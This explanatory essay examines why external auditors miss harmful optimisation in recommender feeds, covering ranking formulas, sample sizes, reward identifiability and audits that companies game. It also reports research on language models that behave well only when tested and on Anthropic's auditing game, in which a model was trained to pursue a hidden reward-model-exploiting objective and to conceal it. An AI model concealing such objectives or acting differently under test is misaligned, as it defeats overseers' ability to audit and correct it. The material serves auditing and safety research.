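# Why outside auditors miss harmful optimisation in large automated systems, and what access would let them see it

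## How these systems are tuned, and what an outsider can see

Recommender systems are programs that choose which items a person sees and in what order. They fill social media feeds, and *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) lists news aggregators, streaming services, online shops and advertising among their other uses. They appeal to people partly because nobody can search for news they have not yet heard about. The companies that run these systems keep tuning them towards an *objective*, the quantity that engineers build or train a system to increase, such as predicted minutes of viewing. Sometimes the tuning raises the objective, or the measurements around it, but leaves some users worse off. This is called *harmful optimisation*, whether or not anyone intended it.

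An *external audit* is an examination of such a system by people who do not work for the company that runs it. External auditors have mostly studied what users can see. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) cites a review of 176 algorithm audits, only one of which looked at source code.

### One feed, step by step

X, formerly Twitter, offers the clearest view, because it has published parts of its ranking code several times since 2023. When a user opens the For You timeline, the software first gathers candidate posts, about 1,700 in the version X released in 2025. Some come from accounts the user follows and the rest from strangers whose posts match the user's interests. Filters remove posts that are more than 48 hours old or that the user has already seen. A machine-learning model then estimates how likely the user is to react to each remaining post in each of 15 ways, such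 as liking, replying to or reposting it.

Twitter's formula multiplies each of those probabilities by a weight and adds the products to get a score, S = Σ wₖpₖ, where pₖ is the predicted probability of reaction k and wₖ is its weight. Posts with higher scores go higher in the feed. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* explained the formula when Twitter first published it in 2023. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) gives the 2023 weights as 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a repost and 0.5 for a like.

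Changing those weights can reverse the order of two posts. In an invented example, the model gives post A a 1% chance of a reply, 2% of a repost and 10% of a like. Post B gets 0.2%, 4% and 20%. Under the 2023 weights A scores 0.205 and B scores 0.167, so A comes first. In August 2026 X published new weights, in which a reply counts for 5.0. If the other two weights stay as they were, A drops to 0.12 and B to 0.15, so B comes first, although neither the posts nor the reader has changed. Li and Gao distinguish the probabilities, which are forecasts and can be accurate or inaccurate, from the weights, which are the platform's judgement of what each reaction is worth.

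By default, the 2025 code then multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the user does not follow the account that posted it, and by 0.75 again if the post is a reply, so a reply from an unfollowed account keeps about 56% of its score. Finally, the software inserts advertisements and suggested accounts and displays the feed.

Facebook's feed works similarly. According to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, a public description updated in June 2026, a lightweight model cuts the pool to about 500 posts. Other models predict, for instance, how likely the user is to scroll past a post, or to follow a link off Facebook and stay on the other site. Meta's *Ranking and content* adds that the company surveys people on whether a post was worth their time and uses the answers to predict which other posts they would find worthwhile. The June description lists dozens of inputs but gives no weights.

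The system logs what the user does next and uses the log to shape later feeds. Meta's listed inputs include the seconds a user spent on status updates over the past 14 days and the number of times they hurried past the same friend's posts in the past week. Analysts also compute metrics from the log. Satisfaction is hard to measure and clicks are easy to count, so companies often rely on a *proxy metric*, a measurable number that stands in for what they care about.

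Suppose an engineer wants to lower the weight on replies. The team would usually run an *A/B test*, a randomised experiment in which some users get the changed product and others keep the current one. Beforehand, analysts check the test's *statistical power*, the chance that it will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. After some days or weeks, they compare the two groups. Because users were assigned at random, the difference between the groups' averages is an estimate of the *treatment effect*, the difference in outcome that the change causes. The team then reads the results and decides whether to launch. The test leaves an *experiment record* of what the engineers changed, which users they included, what they measured, the results and the decision.

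If the change launches, it becomes the current version, and the next proposal has to beat it. Large companies run hundreds of these tests at once. Bekavac and Mayer found that the live values of some settings in X's code can differ between experiment groups, so two people who open the app at the same moment may see posts ranked under different rules. Other businesses run similar loops with products or advertisements instead of posts. Ruggero Lazzaroni, a doctoral researcher at the University of Graz, argues in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) that AI companies, too, optimise their language models for engagement, at the expense of truth and users' mental health.

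### How a working loop can do harm

Every step above can go as planned and still hurt people, partly because a proxy can diverge from what it stands for. In 2016 Facebook added emoji reactions, including an angry face, to its like button. It later weighted a reaction at five times a like because reactions seemed a better sign of attention. Meßmer and Degeling (2023), in *Auditing Recommender Systems*, report that critics blamed the weighting for spreading misinformation and violent content, and that users got less problematic material after Facebook reversed it. The metric had worked correctly, in that people did react to those posts.

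*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) measured such a gap directly. The researchers surveyed 715 randomly selected X users about their personal values, using a standard scale of 19 values ranging from humility to hedonism. They also scored the posts in each person's For You feed and in the feed of accounts the person had chosen to follow. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that posts at odds with a user's values were more likely to be amplified into the For You feed than posts in line with them. People engage more with what they disagree with, and the system responds by showing them more of it. This is evidence of a mismatch but does not yet show harm. Some people may benefit from seeing views they dislike, and Michael Bernstein, the study's senior author, does not want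 feeds to show people only views they agree with. But a company that watched engagement alone could not tell whether the mismatch was helping or harming a user.

Averages can also hide harm to a minority of users. If a change makes 95% of users one point happier on a satisfaction scale and the other 5% ten points less happy, the average rises by 0.45 points and the team launches the change. Breaking the result down by group would reveal the loss only if the company had recorded what sets the 5% apart (insomnia, say, or a gambling problem) and had enough of those users in the test to distinguish the loss from noise.

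Real feeds treat groups very differently. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,120 *simulated accounts* on X during the 2024 US presidential election. A researcher or a program operates such an account in imitation of a user, to record what the system shows it. Compared with the chronological Following feed, the For You feed raised the share of toxic content by 80.3% for accounts that posed as left-leaning users. For right-leaning ones, the estimate was −4.0%, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. These figures measure exposure, not its effects on people. Their mean is about 38%, which describes neither group, so an auditor who reported only the mean would have missed the main finding.

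Harm can also build up in steps too small to detect. Suppose that 100 launches in a row each lower some measure of well-being by 0.1%, and that the company's tests can reliably detect only drops of 0.5% or more. Nearly every launch would pass, but together they would lower the measure by about 9.5% if their effects simply compound. Changes can also interact. An *interaction effect* is the amount by which the effect of one change depends on whether another change is also present. For example, extra notifications and autoplaying videos might each be harmless alone but together reduce teenagers' sleep by an hour.

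This is a practical concern because these companies change their systems often and divide the work among separate teams. Elon Musk, X's owner, said in March 2023 that the algorithm would change every 24 to 48 hours. Meta's *Explaining ranking* describes systems that change often, several of which may sit behind one product. Meßmer and Degeling point out that YouTube's homepage, search page, autoplay and short-video section are separate products, each with its own development team and objectives. So the person who approves one change may know little about the others. Companies can measure the combined effect of many changes with a *holdout group*, users whom they keep on an older version for months. But this reveals harm only if the company tracks metrics that reflect it. If it tracks only viewing time, 100 slightly harmful launches may look like a success.

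### Who does the looking

*Internal auditors* can read design documents, question engineers and look up live settings, which is more than anyone else on this list can usually do. But they answer to the company whose product they are judging. Their access is also less complete than it sounds. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2021) observes in *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems in social media platforms* that individual engineers at large companies rarely understand how all the parts of a platform operate.

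Some external auditors are firms paid by the company they audit. EU law now requires the largest platforms to commission such audits. These firms may get documents and interviews that no academic would, but the company is their client. Meßmer and Degeling warn of "audit-washing", in which a platform uses an audit to legitimise its practices without changing them.

*Independent researchers*, including academics, journalists and campaign organisations, choose their own questions and publish what they find. They usually have access only to the public product, and legal and ethical limits restrict what they may collect from it.

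Regulators can compel answers as far as their country's law allows. The Ada Lovelace Institute argues that they need evidence about a company's policies, the processes staff use to carry them out, and the outcomes for users. Technical tests mainly measure outcomes, so regulators have to interview people and read documents to learn about policies and processes.

### Kinds of access

What an auditor can find out depends largely on what information the company provides and what it doesn't stop them from collecting themselves.

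*Black-box access* only lets an auditor give a system inputs and see its outputs, as with the 1,120 simulated accounts on X. Researchers can also use *data donation*, in which real users share their records or screens. With either method, the auditor may learn that a feed favours toxic posts for some users but not which part of the system is responsible.

*White-box access* is the ability to inspect a system's code, weights and internal activity. X's releases give outsiders only part of this access. Bekavac and Mayer started from the finished timeline in the 2025 code and traced each decision back towards its source. At 13 points they reached something the release did not contain. The missing items included the ranking model and the live values of all 30 ranking weights, which appear only as zeros in the public code. An outsider could tell that an author's paid checkmark goes into the ranking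 model, but not whether it raises or lowers the post's score.

X published a rewritten system in January 2026, again without the weights, the trained model or its training data. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Engadget that nobody could really audit the platform with that release. Li and Gao note that the August release did include weights, and Social Media Today reports that it also included code that affects a post's visibility.

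Even complete code would not show how much a ranking rule changes a post's reach. Twitter's 2023 formula multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by four for their followers and by two for everyone else. The Knight First Amendment Institute explained that the gain in reach could still be less than twofold or more than fourfold, depending on the user and the post, because a higher score changes who sees a post and their reactions change its later scores. Only Twitter could know how much reach a subscription bought, and only if it had run an A/B test.

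Seeing the results of such a test is a form of what auditors call *outside-the-box access*, which means access to material about a system, such as its training data, design documents, goals and test results. Meta's public description of the Facebook feed is a modest example. Experiment records are much more informative because they contain both how a change affected users and what the company knew when it launched the change, but companies rarely show them to outsiders.

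*Experimental access* is the right to have a randomised experiment run on the live system, or to choose what it measures. During the 2020 US election, Guess and colleagues, working with Meta, switched some Facebook and Instagram users to a reverse-chronological feed and measured the effect. Reading code or watching a feed cannot substitute for this, because neither provides a comparison group of real people. Some researchers argue that black-box access is not enough for a serious audit.

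A harmful launch could look the same as a harmless one to each of these observers. The team that approved it sees a test result in which the main metric rose. A user sees a feed slightly different from last week's, as it always is. A researcher with simulated accounts may record a shift in content but can't observe anyone's sleep or mood, and a reader of the code sees that one number has changed. The question is which harms each observer could detect with the access they have, and which would pass for the system's normal operation.

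## What mathematics says can be learned from outputs alone

Mathematicians and computer scientists have worked out how much an auditor with black-box access can learn in principle. Some questions can't be answered from any number of outputs, and others require a much larger sample than outsiders can usually recruit. These results also assume that the auditor sees what ordinary users see, which a company may have reasons to prevent.

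### Different objectives, identical feeds

Suppose a feed has three posts to rank. The company's models predict that a user will spend 8 minutes on post A, 5 on B and 2 on C, and that the user's satisfaction afterwards, on a scale from 0 to 1, will be 0.9 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.3 for C. Ranking by minutes and ranking by satisfaction both give the order A, B, C. An auditor who saw only this order could not tell which objective the company had chosen, however many times the feed ranked these posts.

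We now add post D, with 9 predicted minutes and a predicted satisfaction of 0.2. It's the sort of video people find hard to stop watching and later wish they had skipped.

| Post | Predicted minutes | Predicted satisfaction | Rank by minutes | Rank by satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0.9 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 5 | 0.6 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 0.3 | 4 | 3 |
| D | 9 | 0.2 | 1 | 4 |

D comes first under one objective and last under the other, so if these are the only two candidates, a single ranking shows which one the system uses. Usually there are more candidates, because real feeds, like X's, add several predictions together with weights. Suppose the score is minutes + λ × satisfaction, where λ is the number of minutes the company would give up for a full point of satisfaction. A, B and C stay in the same order for any non-negative λ, but D's position depends on λ. D comes first if λ is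 below about 1.4, second between 1.4 and 10, third between 10 and 70, and last above 70.

So one well-chosen post narrows the possibilities a lot. If D came second, the auditor could then try a post with 11 predicted minutes and a satisfaction of 0.3, which beats A only if λ is below 5. A few more posts chosen this way would give a close estimate of λ. But to choose them, the auditor has to know the company's predictions for each post, and outsiders generally don't.

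Researchers study this problem as *inverse reinforcement learning*, inferring the reward that an agent pursues from what the agent does. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish harmless ambiguity from the kind that matters. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 lead to the same choices as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so the two sets differ only in units. A constant reward, which makes every action equally good, fits any behaviour, and no experiment can exclude it. The ambiguity that matters arises when two rewards would lead to different choices somewhere, but not in the situations observed so far, as with posts A, B and C. Amin and Singh prove that an observer who can design any environment, and watch an optimal agent act in it, can eliminate this ambiguity. The number of experiments grows only logarithmically, as in guessing a number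 by repeated halving.

An observer who can't choose the environment can learn less, even with unlimited data. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which rewards remain indistinguishable for each of several kinds of data. One family of such rewards comes from adding a bonus of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to every step. Here s is the situation before the step, s′ is the situation after it, γ is the discount on future rewards and Φ is any function of the situation. The agent in effect gains points for entering a situation and loses them on leaving, so its best course of action stays the same.

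Whether such ambiguity is a problem depends on what the auditor wants to know. An auditor can predict how a feed will rank more posts like A, B and C without knowing whether it maximises minutes or satisfaction, but needs to know which it maximises to predict what will happen when creators start making posts like D. Skalse and colleagues prove that if actions have different consequences in a new environment, a reward inferred from the old one may be essentially unconstrained where the two environments differ. The result depends on letting the reward vary with what happens after each action. By analogy, an auditor who inferred a feed's objective from accounts posing as adults might have learned little about how it treats teenagers, who react differently to the same posts.

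Skalse and colleagues also found that noisy choices can reveal more than perfect ones. If a judge comparing two options errs more often when they are close in value, the error rate over many trials shows how far apart they are. A judge who never errs reveals only which option is better. Similarly, a feed that strictly sorts posts by score shows an outsider the order of the posts but not the gaps between their scores. As a remedy, they suggest combining kinds of data that are ambiguous in different ways, or data from several environments.

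#### What if the system is bad at its job?

These results assume that the agent pursues its reward competently, or at least that the observer knows how it errs. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, where they are interested in people, whose choices reflect biases as well as preferences. They describe an agent as a reward R together with a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour π, so that p(R) = π. Any behaviour is compatible with any reward, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces that behaviour regardless. An agent that competently maximises R also behaves exactly like one whose reward is −R and who mistakenly minimises it. Someone who guesses the reward from behaviour alone, and acts on the guess, can't rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst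 possible one.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out the absurd ones, because they are also very simple. If complexity is measured by the length of the shortest program that describes an explanation, "it ignores its reward and just does this" is among the simplest, and the explanation with everything reversed is about as simple as the sensible one. Part of this argument is only semi-formal, since the measure depends on the programming language. But if it is right, watching the agent in more environments won't help, and the observer has to make an assumption about the planner or the reward that can't come from observation.

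That assumption is easier to defend for ranking software than for people, because code that sorts posts by score generally sorts them correctly. But the predictions behind the scores may be wrong. Suppose the satisfaction model predicts 0.95 for D when the correct value is 0.2. A feed that maximises predicted satisfaction will then put D at the top, as a feed that maximises minutes would. Users suffer either way, and an outsider sees the same ranking. But the company should retrain its model in the first case and change its objective in the second.

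Recent work mostly strengthens the case for choosing inputs well. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) builds on proofs that two sufficiently different environments can be enough to resolve the ambiguity. Its method estimates which environment would be most informative and observes the agent there next. In experiments, it learned an equally useful reward from as little as a fifth of the demonstrations other methods needed. The choice of environment can matter more than the number. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two small grid worlds that differ only in layout. Feedback from one grid recovers a reward that works in both, while feedback from the other leaves the reward ambiguous.

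Villin and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features that the observer knows, and that the agent is close to optimal. X's published formula is a weighted sum, so that part of the assumption fits at least one real feed. But the features are the model's predictions for each post, which users never see. If X let an auditor log those predictions next to each post's position, the auditor could probably estimate the relative weights without X disclosing them. Researchers have planted hidden objectives themselves to test how often auditors find them in practice.

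An auditor doesn't always need to know a system's objective to show that it causes harm. They can show that a feed makes people sleep badly by measuring their sleep with and without it, though this often requires many participants.

### Why small and rare harms escape small studies

If a study uses an A/B test with two equal groups, the number of people it needs in each is roughly

n ≈ 16σ²/δ²

where δ is the smallest difference worth detecting and σ² is the variance of the outcome, a measure of how much people differ from one another. The 16 comes from two conventions. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and ask for 80% statistical power. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n), and to satisfy both conventions δ must be about 2.8 of those standard errors. Rearranging gives 2 × 2.8² = 15.7, which statisticians round up. Because δ is squared,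 an effect half as large takes four times as many people to detect.

Suppose that 2.0% of users have a serious sleep problem in a given month and that a new version of the feed raises this to 2.1%. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p), or about 0.02 here. The study therefore needs 16 × 0.02/0.001², or about 320,000 people in each group. On a platform with a billion users, the same rise would mean a million more people with a serious sleep problem each month.

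An outside researcher might be able to recruit a panel of 1,000 volunteers. By splitting them into two groups, the researcher could reliably detect an increase in sleep problems only if the feed raised the rate by about 3 percentage points, to roughly 5%, which is more than double the rate without it. A finding of no significant effect would therefore be consistent with a million extra cases.

The required sample is much larger when a change hurts only a few people and nobody knows which. Suppose it harms 1% of users, lowering each one's score on some scale of well-being by half a standard deviation. Then δ is 0.5σ among the people harmed, but only 0.005σ averaged over everyone. Because the effect is 100 times smaller, the sample has to be 10,000 times larger.

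| Whom the study compares | Share whom the change harms | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| All users | 1% | 640,000 |
| Users with a warning sign, such as past insomnia | 20% | 1,600 |
| Only the users at risk | 100% | 64 |

An auditor who can identify the vulnerable users needs only 64 per group. If the auditor had to screen the general public to find those 128 people, that would mean questioning about 12,800, which is still only a hundredth of the 1.28 million the study would otherwise need. Even an imperfect warning sign greatly reduces the sample needed, as the middle row shows.

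An auditor who doesn't know which trait matters could test 100 candidate groups separately, with a stricter standard of proof to limit false alarms. Dividing the 5% risk of a false alarm by 100 raises the multiplier in the formula from 16 to about 37. For a trait that picks out exactly the right people, the auditor would then need about 150 people per group instead of 64. So searching for the vulnerable group takes fairly few extra people, provided that someone has recorded the traits and that enough people have each of them. This is a good reason to want a platform's own data, or the right to add a few questions to its surveys, either of which would help much more than a bigger outside panel.

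Other refinements help less. If researchers measure everyone before the change as well as after, and the two measurements correlate at 0.7, they can remove about half of the variance and so need about half as many people. However, detecting an interaction effect between two changes usually takes more people than detecting the effect of either one.

The formula also assumes random assignment. Someone who compares heavy users of a feed with light users can collect millions of records and still not know whether the feed keeps people awake or people who can't sleep open the feed. A bigger sample reduces random error but doesn't resolve this ambiguity. Outsiders without experimental access often face both problems.

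It is easier to learn what a system shows or decides than how people fare, because a program can query the system thousands of times. But a precise answer can still take many queries. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, consider a regulator who wants to estimate, to within an error of ε, how differently a company's model treats two groups, such as men and women applying for loans. With random sampling, the regulator needs on the order of 1/ε² queries. For an error of one percentage point, that's 10,000, give or take a constant factor.

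A regulator who chooses each query based on earlier answers can sometimes need far fewer queries. For certain simple linear rules with d inputs, the number of queries grows as d log(1/ε), which for ten inputs is about 46, again up to a constant. But the regulator has to know that the company uses a rule of this kind. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) proves a lower bound on the number of queries that any auditor choosing queries this way needs in the worst case, even if the company manipulates nothing.

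### When the audit sees a different system

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had installed software in some of its diesel cars that detected emissions tests and ran the full pollution controls only during them. On the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The agency's notice covered about 482,000 cars in the United States, and Volkswagen later said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. The test equipment had worked properly, and repeating the test would have produced the same result. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy by putting portable instruments in the cars and driving them on ordinary roads.

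Computer scientists have since developed a theory of audits that a company may try to game. Most of it concerns models that make yes-or-no decisions about two groups of people. The usual measure is the *demographic parity gap*, the difference between the two groups' rates of favourable answers. A feed ranks thousands of items for each user and is harder to analyse, so the theory's numerical results don't apply to it, although much of the reasoning does.

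#### Answers meant for the auditor

Laws increasingly require platforms to offer regulators an official data feed, known as an API, but the company can see who is using it. *On the relevance of APIs facing fairwashed audits* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) examines whether a regulator can catch doctored answers by also collecting data covertly, as a mystery shopper would, and comparing the two sets of data.

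A regulator can check a platform's official data feed against data it collects covertly from the public website, but how well this works depends on whether it knows how the two should match. If the feed is a convenient copy of the website, any mismatch is evidence of tampering, but with enough queries the regulator could run the whole audit from the website and ignore the feed. If the feed contains information that users never see, and the regulator doesn't know how that information should relate to what they do see, the regulator needs the feed but can't check it. Most real audits are presumably in between, with covert data verifying some official answers but not all. Covert data is also slow to collect, because platforms limit how quickly an account can make requests and try to block automated ones.

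Searches can mislead regulators even when nobody falsifies a record, as a case involving Meta shows. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report on Meta's Ad Library, a searchable archive of advertisements. According to the report, Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators were using to find scam advertisements, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted what it found. The deletions presumably spared some people from being cheated, but regulators could no longer use their searches to judge how common scams were among the advertisements they hadn't searched for.

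Auditors can also defend themselves by knowing some of the right answers beforehand. An auditor of content moderation, for instance, could hold a set of posts that any fair filter must let through. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) proves that such knowledge doesn't protect the auditor if the company has it too, because there will then always be a set of answers that looks both fair and honest. Public benchmark datasets are therefore a poor basis for checking a company that might cheat.

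Private knowledge helps, but not always enough. In simulated audits using US census data on employment and photographs of celebrities, a company could typically hide a gap of 10 to 20 percentage points between two groups. When the number of queries rose from 100 to 5,000, the amount a company could hide fell to zero in one task, recognising whether a person was smiling. Honest models are very accurate at that task, so doctored answers are easy to spot. In the other tasks examined, some unfairness stayed hidden however many queries the auditor made. That's worrying for audits of feeds, because people agree much less about which post a feed should show next than about whether someone is smiling.

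Godinot and colleagues start from how few answers a company has to falsify to hide a disparity. In a balanced audit of 400 queries, changing two answers could be enough to hide one percentage point. If the auditor already knows the true answers to k of the n queries, and the company can't tell which ones, the auditor catches a company that falsifies m answers with probability 1 − (1 − m/n)ᵏ. An auditor who knows 20 of the 400 answers has about a 10% chance of catching a company that falsifies two answers and an 88% chance of catching one that falsifies 40.

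The protocol is designed to make the company falsify many more answers to hide the same disparity. The company has to answer a much longer list of questions than the auditor will use, and encryption keeps it from learning which ones the auditor will use. A regulator would need the power to impose this procedure, and would still need some true answers from an independent source, such as ordinary users' access.

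#### Passing the audit and then changing the system

A company could also answer every question honestly and replace its model the next day. Yan and Zhang call an audit *manipulation-proof* if its estimate would stay within ε of the truth for any model the company could switch to without contradicting the answers it has already given. An accurate estimate can fail this test. In their example, an auditor checks a random half of the people in one group and estimates the parity gap correctly, but the company can still change its decisions about the other half, which can move the gap by 50 percentage points.

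If the auditor knows that the company uses a simple type of model, the answers to a few well-chosen questions limit what all the other answers can be. This advantage disappears when the model is flexible enough to produce any pattern of answers. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) proves that no way of choosing questions for such a model beats picking them at random, because one answer carries no information about the next. The parity gaps the company could still have span a range of 2 minus the sum of the shares of each group that the auditor has checked. Checking 10% of both groups leaves a range of 1.8, out of a maximum of 2.

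Real models can't produce every pattern, so Godinot and colleagues also trained four types of model, from linear models to boosted decision trees, under a total of 500 settings on three datasets. More flexible models generally left more room for manipulation after a random audit. On two of the datasets, the most flexible models left close to the theoretical maximum. The effect was weaker on the third dataset, which was about criminal reoffending. Large modern models are more flexible still, and the researchers argue that regulators should get more than black-box access.

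Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated that a company can widen the gap after an audit by at least (N − B)/s, however well the auditor chooses which decisions to check. Here N is the number of decisions the company would have to reverse to make the gap as wide as possible, B is the number the auditor can check, and s is the size of the larger group.

Suppose a lender approves half of the applicants in each of two groups of 1,000. To create the widest gap, it would approve the 500 it had rejected in one group and reject the 500 it had approved in the other, so N is 1,000. If an auditor checks 200 of those 1,000 decisions, the gap could still be as large as 80 percentage points. To reduce the bound to zero, the auditor would have to check all 1,000 of them, out of 2,000 decisions in total.

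No sensible lender would do this, because it would turn away its good customers and lend to people it had judged a bad risk. The proofs cover worst cases, and the models in Verma and colleagues' experiments stayed below the theoretical bound. A second audit with fresh questions would also easily expose such a switch. Still, the proofs establish that passing an audit reveals little about decisions the auditor didn't check, unless something other than the answers holds the company to the model it showed.

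This is a problem for feeds even if everyone is honest. If X's algorithm changes every day or two, as Elon Musk said it would, an auditor who spends three months on a report will describe a system that no longer exists. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues point out that one-off audits are weak and call for continuous or adaptive ones.

*Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) compares what auditors could catch at different levels of disclosure, assuming that companies may describe their work vaguely but won't risk outright lies. If a company edits a model by hand to make it look better, black-box tests won't reveal the edit, but an auditor with both the code and the training data will see it. It's harder to catch a company that trains many models in the ordinary way and presents the one that looks best, because the code and data are genuine and retraining reproduces the chosen model. The paper suggests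 that companies should register their plans in advance, so that auditors can check the code and data against them.

#### Passing the test without fixing the problem

An audit score is itself a proxy metric, so a company can improve it without helping anyone. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (2026) proposes a scoring method meant to reward platforms only for showing less harmful material, not for replacing it with other harmful material that scores better. The method separates the audit's labels from the actual harm and explicitly allows for the mismatch between them. It doesn't stop a platform from lobbying over the audit's rules or passing threshold, which may well be easier than gaming the score.

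Chatbots can raise a version of the Volkswagen problem without anyone planning the deception. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) considers language models whose behaviour can depend on signs that a conversation is a test. A finite set of tests can't establish that such a model is *aligned*, meaning that it follows the intended goals and rules in general, because a model that behaves well only under test produces the same results as one that behaves well everywhere. Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model to show that behaviour can differ in this way, but the difference could also arise by accident if training happened to fit a model to the style of common tests.

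The result depends on the model being able to detect some cue that it is being tested, which is harder when tests are better disguised. Testing is still useful, because a model that gives dangerous advice in a test has a real fault, whatever it does elsewhere. But passing a test only shows how the model behaves under similar conditions.

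## Tests in which the hidden objective is known

When an audit of a real system finds nothing, nobody can be sure whether the auditors missed a problem or there was none to find. Researchers can avoid this by training a model to have a particular fault and asking people who don't know the fault to look for it. The researchers can then check whether the audit found the right fault. The main experiments of this kind use language models, the systems behind chatbots, rather than feeds, but they directly test how much different kinds of access help.

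### One model and four teams

Companies often train chatbots with a *reward model*, a second model that imitates human judgement and scores the chatbot's answers. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score is a proxy for human judgement, so a chatbot can earn high scores by exploiting the reward model's errors. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave this fault to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by the AI company Anthropic.

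The researchers invented 52 such errors. Reward models supposedly overrated recipes that contained chocolate, for example, and marked answers down for telling people to see a doctor. Another language model wrote fake articles, memos and chat logs describing the errors, and many of these documents cited a fictional Oxford study. The researchers trained Haiku on the documents and then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of the errors but not the other five.

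Haiku began to exploit the other five errors too, which it would have had no reason to do if it had merely picked up 47 habits. It also exploited new errors that it had read about only in a news article in the prompt. The researchers concluded that it had acquired the general objective of doing whatever it believed reward models would score highly. The effect was much weaker when they skipped the fake documents. They also trained the model not to disclose the objective when questioned.

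Four teams then had up to three days to investigate. At first they looked for anything worrying. Later the organisers pointed out an odd habit of ending poems with a verse about the poem itself, and asked each team to explain it and list any other behaviours with the same cause. To succeed, a team had to attribute the habit to the supposed errors of reward models and identify more than 90% of those errors.

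| What the team had | How it found the cause | Hours until it did | Total researcher hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and training data (one researcher) | Inspected internal activity | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Weights and training data | Questioned the model, then inspected internal activity | 11 | 31 |
| Weights and training data, but no tool for interpreting internal activity | Questioned the model, then searched the data for keywords | 6 | 10 |
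| Ability to query the model only | Did not find it | More than 14 | More than 70 |

All three successful teams identified the hidden objective by finding the fake documents, which made up one in 10,000 texts in the largest set of training data they received. Once they had found a few, they could read about the errors or ask the model to list them.

The fastest researcher used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into components that people can often interpret. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours and looked at which components became active. After examining nearly 200 of them, the researcher found one that responded to text about the errors of reward models. The larger team with the same tools first catalogued the model's odd habits and then looked for components that were active when the model showed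 those habits.

The team that did not use sparse autoencoders relied on *prefilling*, which means writing the opening words of the model's answer and having the model continue. They had the model complete a private note about what it should not mention. Some of the completions referred to reward models and to an Oxford study, which gave the team terms to search for in the training data. A coincidence sped up their work slightly, because a made-up name they had noticed in one training example also appeared in a fake document.

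The team without training data identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours. It sometimes came close. When its members asked the model to rate its own sycophancy, or tendency to tell people what they want to hear, the model gave itself an average of 8.5 out of 10. But many objectives can produce the same behaviour, so the team had too many possible explanations. Its members couldn't rule out, for instance, that someone had simply trained the model to write poems the way it did. The training data would have ruled this out, because it contained no poems written that way.

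The team without sparse autoencoders had the model's weights but succeeded without using them, so its result does not show that auditors need to look inside the model. Like the losing team, it learned about the model only by questioning it. It succeeded because it could also search the training data. In the report's terms, it needed outside-the-box access rather than white-box access.

Marks and colleagues later showed that the fastest researcher could also have found the hidden objective without inspecting the model's internals. When they searched the training data by meaning, using the same sentence as the query, the 20th result was a fake document. Internal inspection did help where such a search failed. Searching the data with a recipe full of chocolate mostly returns more recipes. But the component for reward-model errors was active while the model was writing such a recipe, which connected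 the habit to its cause.

The losing team could in principle have won too, because the model would describe the errors if asked directly about the Oxford study. But nobody on the team knew the study existed.

With only four teams, the times in the table are a poor guide to which tools are fastest. The researcher who took 90 minutes was in New York and originally belonged to a larger team, most of whose members were still asleep in California. The organisers made that person a separate team only after seeing the result. The losing team differed from the others both in its access and in coming from outside Anthropic. Anthropic's summary, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), advises against drawing strong conclusions from how the teams compared.

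The game was also unusually easy for those who had the training data, because the data included documents that stated the answer. When a feed learns from clicks to favour upsetting videos, its data contains no such explanation. The model stayed the same throughout the game, whereas a platform may change several times during an audit.

#### The copy that was harder to question

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, planted the same objective in Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights anyone can download. Two prompting methods that had worked on the original failed on the copy. One method gave the model a sentence about "the assistant" to finish instead of asking it a question. It had revealed the supposed errors in 11.4% of attempts on Haiku, but the rate was close to zero on the copy because the copy's training against disclosure had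 worked better.

The replication found an internal component that was active when the model exploited many of the errors. However, the researchers didn't run an auditing game, so they don't know whether a team unaware of the hidden objective would have noticed it among the other components.

### Fifty-six models and an automated auditor

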